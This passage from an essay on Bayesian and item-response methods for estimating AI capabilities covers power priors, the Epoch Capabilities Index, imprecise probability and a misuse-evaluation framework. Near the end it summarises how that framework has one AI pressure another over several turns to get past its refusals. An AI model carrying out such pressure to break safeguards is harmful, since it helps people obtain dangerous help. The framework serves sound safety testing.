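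Under the formula, a sensible weight also depends on how much old data there is. If the predecessor had solved 120 of 400 tasks, half weight would make those results count as 200 tasks. With the spread that justified half weight for 40 tasks, they would count as only about 36. They could never count as more than 40, however many tasks the predecessor had attempted, because measuring the old model more precisely doesn't make the new one more similar to it.

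None of the weights accounts for a trend. If log-odds on these tasks have been rising by 1 a year and the predecessor is a year old, its 30% implies about 54% for the new model, so the old result slightly favors the capability claim. If we discount that result without adjusting it for the trend, it still pulls the estimate in the wrong direction, only less strongly.

Medicine has the same problem. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, combined two trials of high-dose interferon for melanoma, with 286 patients in the first and 427 in the relevant groups of the second. Both trials had the same entry criteria and high-dose treatment. In the first, the death rate without treatment was 1.32 times the rate with it. In the second, the ratio was 1.00, mainly because untreated patients did much better than in the first. Under their statistical model, the estimated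 share of untreated patients who were cured, judged by overall survival, rose from 25% to 49%.

They recommend checking that two data sets are compatible before combining them, and judged these two compatible because the patients had nearly identical characteristics and the estimates overlapped. Overlap is a weak test when the intervals are wide. Two groups can also match on every recorded characteristic and still differ because of something that changed between the dates. Medical researchers have more detailed criteria for using historical data, including a well-known list by Stuart Pocock, which a later section discusses.

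### Letting the data choose the weight

Giving the weight its own prior and learning it from the data works less well than one would expect. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, examined two drug trials in which the outcome occurred in 71.5% and 70.9% of the patients given a certain drug. Although these results were nearly identical, the distribution for the weight barely changed from its prior. The researchers prove that if all weights are equally probable at first, perfect agreement can raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6, even with unlimited data.

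According to *ANPP* (2024), a paper on combining several historical data sets, the learned weight goes to zero as the data grow if there is any discrepancy. In small samples, the weight hardly changes whether the results agree or disagree. In the example with 6 of 10 and 12 of 40, the average weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.44, and the probability of the capability claim is about 0.25.

A *robust mixture prior* responds more sharply to conflict between old and new data. The evaluator gives some probability to the hypothesis that the old data apply in full and the rest to a vague alternative, such as a uniform prior. The new results then raise the probability of whichever hypothesis predicted them better. The table shows what happens for two possible results of the new model if each hypothesis starts at 0.5.

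| New model's result | Probability that the old data apply | Probability of the capability claim under the mixture | Same, with the old data at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| 9 of 10 | Below 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

After 3 successes in 10, close to the predecessor's rate, the probability that the old data apply would rise to 0.72. After 9 in 10, the evaluator in effect discards the old data. This seems right for AI models, where a new version is sometimes a small revision and sometimes a large jump. The starting probability still matters in unclear cases. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the capability claim has a probability of 0.14 after 6 successes in 10, the same as with a power prior at half weight.

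Hariri and colleagues simulated the use of an older version's results as a prior. They made up eight models with fixed chances of success on 30 questions, changed each model slightly at random, and tried to rank the new versions. When there were few new trials, adding old ones gave more accurate rankings. But with 16 old trials per question, the old results eventually made the rankings worse than using no prior, because they outweighed the new ones. The simulated updates were as likely to lower performance as to raise it, so this method could be less accurate for estimating a success rate when real updates steadily improve performance.

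### Uses in AI evaluation

The most developed tool of this kind for AI tests is a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES* and apply to three sets of results. For the third set, whose analysis is closest to the equation above, they ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and varied the reasoning effort of two of the models, o1 and o3-mini. They collected 11,650 results, with about ten attempts per task, and fitted effects for the model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort.

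More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level. It helped o1 on the easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on the hard ones, so an evaluator with only low-effort results for o1 would need different adjustments for easy and hard tasks. A statistical model with reasoning effects also predicted the results better than one without them, provided that it accounted for AI models mostly either passing every attempt at a given task or failing every attempt. The analysis did not include date as a variable.

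Luettgau and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both.

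*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is only a partial reason to prefer hierarchical models, since a strong prior can also keep an estimate stable.

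Testing predictions gives better evidence. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks to estimate each AI model's general ability, then compared the estimates with rankings on four benchmarks it had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 AI models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it appeared on all four benchmarks.

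Analysts can also decide whether to pool results at all by comparing how well different statistical models predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had help from language models with novices who used the internet, on five tasks. The analysts fitted some statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, then chose a partially pooled one because it best predicted results left out of the fit.

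*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) addresses dependence between prompts within a benchmark. Many test prompts are near copies of each other, so a hundred prompts may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would. The method converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar prompts, and assumes a single success rate within each group. It treats the number of groups as unknown. The overall score averages the groups with equal weight.

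They tested this on four sets of security-testing prompts and two small language models. Prediction errors fell by 4% to 73%, and the usual approach overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. However, the results depended on how the software measured similarity. On one set, two measures produced success rates of 0.67 and 0.73 for the same model, with intervals that did not overlap. Grouping the prompts by human labels produced 0.70. Deciding which prompts are alike is itself a small reference class problem, and here the choice of measure changed the estimate by more than the stated margins of error.

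Other researchers use these methods to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program that ends a test once the interval for the success rate is narrow enough. The program assumes that results within a group are exchangeable and that the questions come in random order. Pilditch ran nine evaluations of about 200 questions, with ten attempts per question, and checked where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the final scores by 0.006 on average.

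Such a rule could still miss a rare success, so if the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. The lowest success rate in the nine evaluations was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. It may be better to use the saved attempts to test other set-ups. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few kinds of agent software.

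### When there are only a few groups

The main objection to this approach is that τ determines how much to borrow, and evaluators often have too few groups to estimate it. Pawel and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on the number of data sets and hardly at all on the number of observations in each. With one old and one new data set, evaluators have to estimate a spread from a single difference.

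The second invented example shows how bad this can be. The two results differ by 1.25 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.73. The best-fitting spread, τ, is about 0.7, but the observed difference is only one and a half times as probable under that value as under τ = 0. If τ is 0, the two models have the same success rate, and the capability claim has a probability of 0.025. If τ is 2, a typical gap is as large as that between 30% and 88%, and the claim has a probability of about 0.70. The data fit these two values about equally well, so how much weight each gets depends on the prior on τ.

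Real evaluations are often not much better off. Hardy and colleagues analyzed nine benchmarks, most of which had results from only two kinds of agent software, and the rest from three. They estimated how well one kind preserves the ranking of models found with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They also warn that priors can't replace missing links in the data. If two sets of results have no AI model or agent software in common, a hierarchical model will still produce a comparison between them, but the comparison comes from the prior.

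A prior can be stronger than it looks. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but the one in their analysis of coding and reasoning questions gives 95% probability to a spread between domains of less than 0.2. The two domains actually differed by about 1.8 in log-odds, and it took thousands of answers to outweigh the prior. With ten answers per domain and a spread of 0.2, each domain's own results would have had a weight of about 0.09, and the estimates for coding and reasoning would have been nearly the same. These methods should help most with small, expensive evaluations, but in those evaluations such a prior would largely determine the estimates.

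The usual reply is that stating the assumption as a prior lets other researchers criticize it. Luettgau and colleagues make this argument and add that evaluators often know something useful, for example from earlier models by the same developer. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes, however, that such knowledge can be hard to express as a prior. Even an evaluator with no firm view can vary the assumption. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, for instance, compares the results of giving historical data full weight, half weight and no weight.

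Someone who would rather choose one class and ignore the others is still choosing weights, all of them 0 or 1. Weighting doesn't settle which weights are right, but it makes a vague dispute about relevance narrower. In the second example, the capability claim is more likely than not only if the predecessor's 40 tasks count for fewer than five, which means that success rates typically change by more than the gap between 30% and 52% from one version to the next. Evaluators could check that against earlier pairs of models and successors. With precise scores for three such pairs, the standard error of the estimated spread would be about 50% of its value, and with thirty pairs it would be about 13%.

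## Putting all results on one ability scale

The hierarchical models in the previous section treat differences between tasks as random variation. Some researchers try to measure the differences instead. If we know how much harder the target tasks are than the tasks a model has already attempted, we can roughly predict its performance on them from its existing results. All the results then provide evidence about a *latent ability*, an unobserved quantity inferred from scores on many tests of differing difficulty.

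### Item response theory

Educational testers developed *item response theory* to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question at the same time. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960,

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the hierarchical equation from the previous section without the terms for elicitation and date. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A later version multiplies θ − b by a *discrimination* parameter, which is larger for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply.

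Both versions make the strong assumption that a test-taker with more ability has a better chance on every question, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out. Under this assumption, an AI model that is better than another at chemistry must also be better at poetry.

If this assumption holds, the classes in the track-record example no longer conflict. Short tasks with full tools are an easy test, and long tasks under bare prompting are a hard one. A model that passes the first and fails the second probably has an ability between the two difficulties. The difficulty of the target tasks under the best elicitation is also between them, so the evaluator needs to know where.

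Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 140 and the hard one 160, on a scale where each point changes the log-odds of passing by 0.2. Suppose also that every ability was equally probable before testing. The capability claim is true if the new model's ability at least equals the target tasks' difficulty. If the model passes one test and fails the other, the claim's probability is 0.68 for a target difficulty of 145, 0.50 for 150, and 0.32 for 155. The evaluator would need each earlier model's results to estimate these difficulties, but the track record contains only totals.

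### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 in the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An AI model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. One with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

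The method can compare benchmarks even when no single model has taken them all, as long as a chain of other results connects them. In an invented example with one link, benchmarks A and B each have a slope of 0.1, and only model Q has taken both.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested (expected score 12%) |
| Q | 73% | 27% |
| R | Not tested (expected score 88%) | 50% |

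Based on its scores, Q's ability is 10 points above the difficulty of A and 10 points below that of B, so B is 20 points harder than A. R's ability equals the difficulty of B. That puts R 20 points above the difficulty of A, so it should score 88% on A.

This estimate depends on Q's scores. If leaked questions had raised Q's score on A to 88%, B would seem 30 points harder than A, and R's expected score on A would rise to 95%, even though R's own result was sound. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many links like Q. Epoch AI therefore includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as the one for guessing. A new model tested on only two or three benchmarks has no index value, although this is when an evaluator would find one most useful.

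### From an ability to a probability

Suppose a new model has an estimated ability of 150, with a 90% interval from 147 to 153, and the target tasks have a difficulty of 148 and a slope of 0.1. If the curve were exact, the capability claim would be true whenever the model's ability was at least 148. A normal distribution for the ability gives this a probability of 0.86.

Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve. Epoch AI assumes they follow a beta distribution around it, with a spread that differs between benchmarks. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points near a score of 50%, the probability that the model scores at least half falls to 0.68. The difficulty of the target tasks is also an estimate. If its 90% interval runs from 140 to 156, the probability falls further.

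| Uncertainty included | Probability of scoring at least half |
|---|---|
| Ability | 0.86 |
| Ability and scatter around the curve | 0.68 |
| Ability, scatter and target difficulty | 0.62 |

The second row requires the extra assumption that the new model's departure from the curve is like a random draw from earlier models' departures on the same tasks. This is direct inference again, but the reference class is now the set of earlier models tested on the target tasks, and the relevant frequency is how often they beat their expected scores by a given amount. A model trained specifically for the target tasks may not belong in that class.

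Some of the scatter comes from models' real strengths and weaknesses, and some comes from the limited number of questions or poor elicitation. Only the strengths and weaknesses affect whether a capability claim is true. Epoch AI's formula doesn't separate these causes, so if we knew the target difficulty exactly, the right probability would probably be between 0.68 and 0.86.

The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index. In the example, if the true difficulty were 143 instead of 148, the probability in the second row would be 0.94. So the method is likely to understate the chance that a model has a capability that earlier models mostly lacked, and those are often the capabilities evaluators worry about.

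### How well the scale predicts

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The exact shape of the curve mattered little, since straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well.

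These figures mostly show that the formula can describe the data used to fit it. A better test is whether ability predicts performance on other tasks. Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The typical individual benchmark explained 62%, among the 18 with enough data to compare. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps, although the time-horizon tasks were mostly about software, which several of the benchmarks also cover.

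The forecasts have been less accurate. Ho and colleagues checked what they would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the trend among models that were the best when they came out. They chose this date as a hard test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month, and every later record in the data belonged to one of them. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low.

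This seems to have happened again in 2026. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year before. Its trend line gives about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Both forecasts were too low, and an evaluator who relied on either trend would have underestimated the new models, although one result at the edge of an interval doesn't show that the interval was wrong.

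Extending a trend also depends on how the scale is spaced. The essay *General capability* argues that, as with IQ, modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. This matters for claims about the speed of progress, but much less for the probability that a capability claim is true at a fixed date, because we could stretch any part of the scale, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and get the same expected scores.

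Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had an ability of 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. GPT-5 had no interval because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale.

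### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what an AI model can do, and they found evidence of this in their own data. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that general ability and a second factor explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. Burnham called the second factor "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

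Including people makes the problem more obvious. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single ability scale can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. In August 2026, researchers extended the index to cover this case. Their Bayesian version measures four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and legacy question answering. It scores nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below most of them on fluid intelligence.

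The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability, by about thirty times the standard error of the difference. Some of that improvement presumably came from the human results, which a single scale can't fit. The advantage may be smaller among AI models alone.

The extra abilities also need more data than the researchers had. The method had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of only about six scores. Repeated runs of the same analysis found different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Nobody had tested any frontier model on the benchmarks that mainly define legacy question answering,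 so the estimates of that ability for frontier models came from the assumptions.

Choosing whether to estimate one ability or four involves much the same trade-off as choosing between a wide and a narrow reference class. An agentic ability is more relevant than a general one to a class of long software tasks, but the evaluator has to estimate it from fewer results.

The right number of abilities varies by subject. Scores on different capability benchmarks correlate strongly, so a single scale works fairly well for them. But for safety tests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that no single ability can summarize the results, and that three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explain 77% of the variation between models. The LSIRM method allows for still more variation by giving every model and question a position in a shared space. It predicts that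 a model will do worse on questions far from its position than its overall ability would suggest.

Researchers can find a common factor without knowing what it measures. In his thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Othniel Kearns argues that the dominant factor that standard factor models find in AI benchmarks is mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks have little else in common. Calling this factor "reasoning ability" would then be a mistake. Someone who used it to predict performance on a new task would mostly be relying on the record of models of similar size, which is an ordinary reference class.

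Kearns proposes a statistical model in which model size affects several separate capabilities, and these capabilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. He tested it on many results from a public leaderboard of open models. His model removed the dominant factor and fitted better than the standard factor model, after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that summarizes benchmark scores and relates them to model size.

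His criticism probably applies less strongly to the ECI. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about sixfold a year, so ability has risen even without more computation. An index that measured only size would not show such a rise. However, the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, and computation is not quite the same as size.

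### When benchmarks saturate

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* once the best models all score near the top. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This was much of the reason for creating the index, because benchmarks of different difficulty can together cover a wider range of abilities than any one of them.

The formula gives a less precise estimate of ability when a score is very high. With Epoch AI's assumptions about scatter, a score of 95% leaves a model's ability 2.3 times as uncertain as a score of 50% on the same benchmark, and a score of 99% leaves it five times as uncertain. A few errors in the answer key can also have a large effect on the estimate when scores are this high. If errors limit even a perfect model to 96%, the formula will treat the missing 4% as a lack of ability.

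Evaluators usually respond to saturated benchmarks by making harder ones, but this is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether they can learn more from the old benchmarks by reading the transcripts, the full records of how a model solved each task. Two models can both get a question right even if one works efficiently and the other makes several mistakes first.

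To test this, the researchers treated past benchmarks as if they had already saturated. They grouped AI models by the half-year of their release and used the models from one half-year, whose abilities were known, as references for estimating the abilities of models from the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. They used only transcripts of correct answers to these questions, so the scores carried no information about ability. They then used item response theory to measure each new model's actual ability on the remaining, harder questions.

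The best method was to have a language model judge which of two transcripts showed more ability. Across 16 new models and four subjects (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), this reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a simple baseline. Other methods, including scoring each transcript separately and measuring features such as its length, did not do significantly better than the baseline. Most of the useful information seemed to be in the models' reasoning. Removing that reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in every subject except mathematics.

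The factor of 5.3 is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline assumed that every new model had the average ability of the previous half-year's models. AI has been improving, so a reasonable guess would be higher. A baseline that extended the trend would have been a fairer comparison.

The method was also unreliable over time. When the researchers repeated the test on earlier half-years as well, comparing transcripts did not improve on the baseline in four of the ten mathematics and science tests. The method underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, when most of the references were older models that worked differently. The same kind of change made the September 2024 forecast too low. Transcripts are probably most useful for comparing models of the same general type, so an evaluator has to judge whether a new model is the same type as the references before relying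 on transcripts.

### Which benchmarks and configurations to include

With an ability scale, the evaluator does not have to choose one of the classes in the track-record example. They still have to decide which results to use, and the estimated ability depends on that choice.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so it also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's ability from the relevant benchmarks alone. Its example is a model with an ability of 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index. Suppose the target is a set of mathematical tasks with a difficulty of 158 and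 a slope of 0.1. The model's expected score is 43% using the general ability and 55% using the mathematical one, so whether it is above or below half depends on which benchmarks the evaluator considers relevant.

The mathematical version seems the obvious choice here, but a narrower version isn't always available. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to make the cybersecurity version. Without them, an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model could attack a computer network would have had to rely on general ability to predict that skill.

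Dividing benchmarks differently also changes the results. Ho and colleagues note that a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The base-rate rule had the same double-counting problem. To check the overall trend, Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time. The estimated yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units in 95% of the repetitions, compared with 0.55 in the full data. The trend is therefore fairly robust to random changes in the selection. But people don't choose benchmarks at random, and a robust trend doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate for a particular model.

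Organizations with their own tests can end up with different scales. According to an independent web page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses a version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one model. Ho and colleagues used the best result when a model had results under several settings. This seems right for a capability claim, which is about the best elicitation known, though the best reported result may be far below what better elicitation could achieve. Ho and colleagues also left out results from the many specialized agent programs for SWE-Bench Verified, because few had results on other benchmarks.

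Taking the best result can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries four equally good settings, and chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the four scores will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. For a score near 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that adds about 2 points on the ability scale. A model with only one reported result doesn't get this advantage, so the index may partly reflect how often people tested each model.

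A single figure also hides how much the settings matter. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Instant at 144, GPT-5.5 at 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 162. The lowest and highest differ by more than a year of progress at the recent rate, and that gap would disappear if Epoch AI treated them as one model and kept only the best scores. The four-ability version partly avoids this by treating each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker. An evaluator who does the same can estimate how much ability extra effort adds, but will have fewer scores for each configuration and so less precise estimates.

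## Giving no single number

With every method so far, the probability of the capability claim depends on choices the evaluator has to make. One reaction is that the claim has no single correct probability. Another is that it may have one, but reporting it alone leaves out too much.

### Hájek's argument

The reference class problem arises for the view that probabilities are frequencies, which Venn and Reichenbach both held. *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that most rival views have the problem as well.

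On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which a claim is true. Someone has to choose the list of cases, as the evaluator did when her report form had two outcomes or three. On the logical view, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence we include. On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. But any set-up has many correct descriptions. For example, "this model on a long task" and "this model on a long task without tools" can both describe the same attempt, and the tendency to succeed may be different for each.

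Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Those who require only that beliefs obey the laws of probability avoid the reference class problem, because they accept any number from 0 to 1 for the capability claim. Hájek thinks avoiding it this way isn't worthwhile, because the resulting theory is no guide to what to believe. Subjectivists who also require beliefs to match known frequencies still face the problem, because they have to say which frequencies.

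The same argument has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients to avoid some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller misidentifies the issue. Devanesan argues that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should count in an individual case, and that calling the result a degree of belief doesn't make this easier.

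Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether a claim has a probability at all, apart from its probability given one fact or another. The epistemological problem is which probability a person should rely on. He answers the metaphysical one by proposing that all probability is conditional. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

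P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek disagrees, and thinks conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability. The formula gives no answer when P(B) is zero or undefined, but the conditional probability may still be clear. A model can have a definite chance of solving a task given ten attempts, even if there is no definite probability that it will get ten.

On this view, the figures in the track-record example don't conflict. The probability of the capability claim is 0.60 given that the model passed the shorter tasks, and 0.20 given that it failed under bare prompting. Both can be true, just as a train can have one speed relative to the ground and another relative to a passing train.

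Hájek concedes that a person who has to act still needs to know which conditional probability to use. The usual advice is to use the one conditioned on everything she knows. For the new model, that is the probability given all three facts, but the record has no frequency for models that fit all three. His argument is more useful as advice on reporting. "60% likely" is incomplete, but other people can check "60% of earlier models that passed the shorter tasks had the capability" and combine it with what they know.

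### How much evidence there is

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Karl Popper gave the example of a coin we know nothing about, where we assign heads a probability of 0.5 on a future toss. We then learn that the coin landed heads in 1,500 of 3,000 tosses. The probability we assign is still 0.5, although we now have very good evidence for it and before we had none.

Peden (2018) explains in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* that Popper drew two objections from this. First, many philosophers call evidence relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, and by that definition the 3,000 tosses are irrelevant. Second, a probability can't represent the difference between having no evidence and having evenly balanced evidence.

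Capability claims can have the same problem. Suppose we initially treat every long-run success rate for a model as equally probable, and the model then solves 1,500 of 3,000 target tasks. The probability that its rate is at least one half is 0.5 both before and after the test, just as the maximum entropy answer in the track-record example is the same with or without the evidence.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument and doubted that anyone could measure it. Kyburg proposed using the width of his probability intervals. In Peden's version,

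weight = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit)

For Popper's coin, the interval before the tosses is 0 to 1, so the weight is 0. If the tosses justify a long-run frequency between 0.47 and 0.53, the weight rises to 0.94. In Kyburg's theory of decisions, the interval also determines the range of reasonable prices for a bet. For a bet that pays $100 on heads, any price from $0 to $100 is reasonable before the tosses, but only prices from $47 to $53 are reasonable afterwards.

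Under this measure, more evidence can reduce the weight. Peden discusses an example from Seidenfeld in which someone wants to know if the volume of a hollow cube is within a certain range. Filling the cube with liquid gives a probability between 0.01 and 0.03. Measuring a rod cut to the length of the cube's edge gives a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. If there are no statistics for cubes with both results, Kyburg's rules give 0.01 to 0.99, and the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02. Peden rejects Keynes's assumption that relevant evidence always adds weight, because learning that two good methods give conflicting results can leave us less well informed about the volume than we thought we were.

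The new AI model is a similar case. With only the base rate, the interval is 0.22 to 0.40 and the weight is 0.82. After the evaluator learns three relevant facts about the model, the interval widens to 0.11 to 0.75 and the weight falls to 0.36.

But an interval can be wide either because there is little data or because the reference classes disagree. Suppose another evaluator has a record of only six similar models, three of them capable. The Wilson interval is 0.19 to 0.81, so the weight is 0.38, almost the same as for the record of 100 models. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would raise this evaluator's weight to 0.75. It would raise the weight in the track-record example only to 0.51, and even unlimited data could not raise it above 0.60, because the classes would still disagree. The evaluator with six models should test more models of the same kind, while the one in the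 track-record example needs to find out why the results conflict. In 1968, Kyburg recommended the measure only for comparing evidence "of the same sort". Peden wants to use it more widely, but this example suggests that Kyburg's restriction was sensible.

Peden accepts that weight doesn't measure everything about the evidence. If we know that exactly half of all tosses land heads, the weight is 1 and no further evidence can raise it, although more tosses could make us more confident that our figure was right. He treats this as a separate question about how reliable the evidence is.

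Bayesians can answer Popper by reporting the whole spread of probability over the coin's long-run frequency of heads. If every frequency was equally probable at first, 95% of the probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975 before the tosses and between about 0.48 and 0.52 after them. So Popper's example is a good argument against reporting only 0.5, but it doesn't show that degrees of belief are the wrong tool.

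### Profiles

Some researchers think the results shouldn't be combined into one figure, because they measure different things. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing whether a language model could help someone cause harm. It divides misuse into three stages. The person needs dangerous knowledge, has to get past the model's refusals, and then needs answers specific enough to act on.

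FUSE measures each stage differently. For knowledge, it applies item response theory to multiple-choice questions to estimate ability in log-odds. For resistance, another AI system puts pressure on the model over several turns, and a language model grades the results on a points scale. For harm, it reports the share of dangerous requests that produce no harmful content and a severity score for the answers when the model complies. Jin and colleagues argue that adding log-odds, points and a proportion would be meaningless, so they report a fixed *profile* with an entry for each stage and compare models entry by entry.

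Researchers tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks. The correlations between knowledge, resistance and severity were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in resistance, and those that resisted well did not give less dangerous answers when they complied. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, but resistance rose in only some. Combining the three measures into a single total could easily have hidden these differences.

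Measurements in different units can be combined into one probability when there is a record of outcomes. Doctors estimate the risk of a heart attack from age in years, blood pressure in millimeters of mercury, and whether the patient smokes. They can do this because researchers followed many patients and found out how often people with each combination had heart attacks. There is fortunately no such record for attacks with AI-designed weapons, and that is a better reason to avoid a single number than the difference in units.

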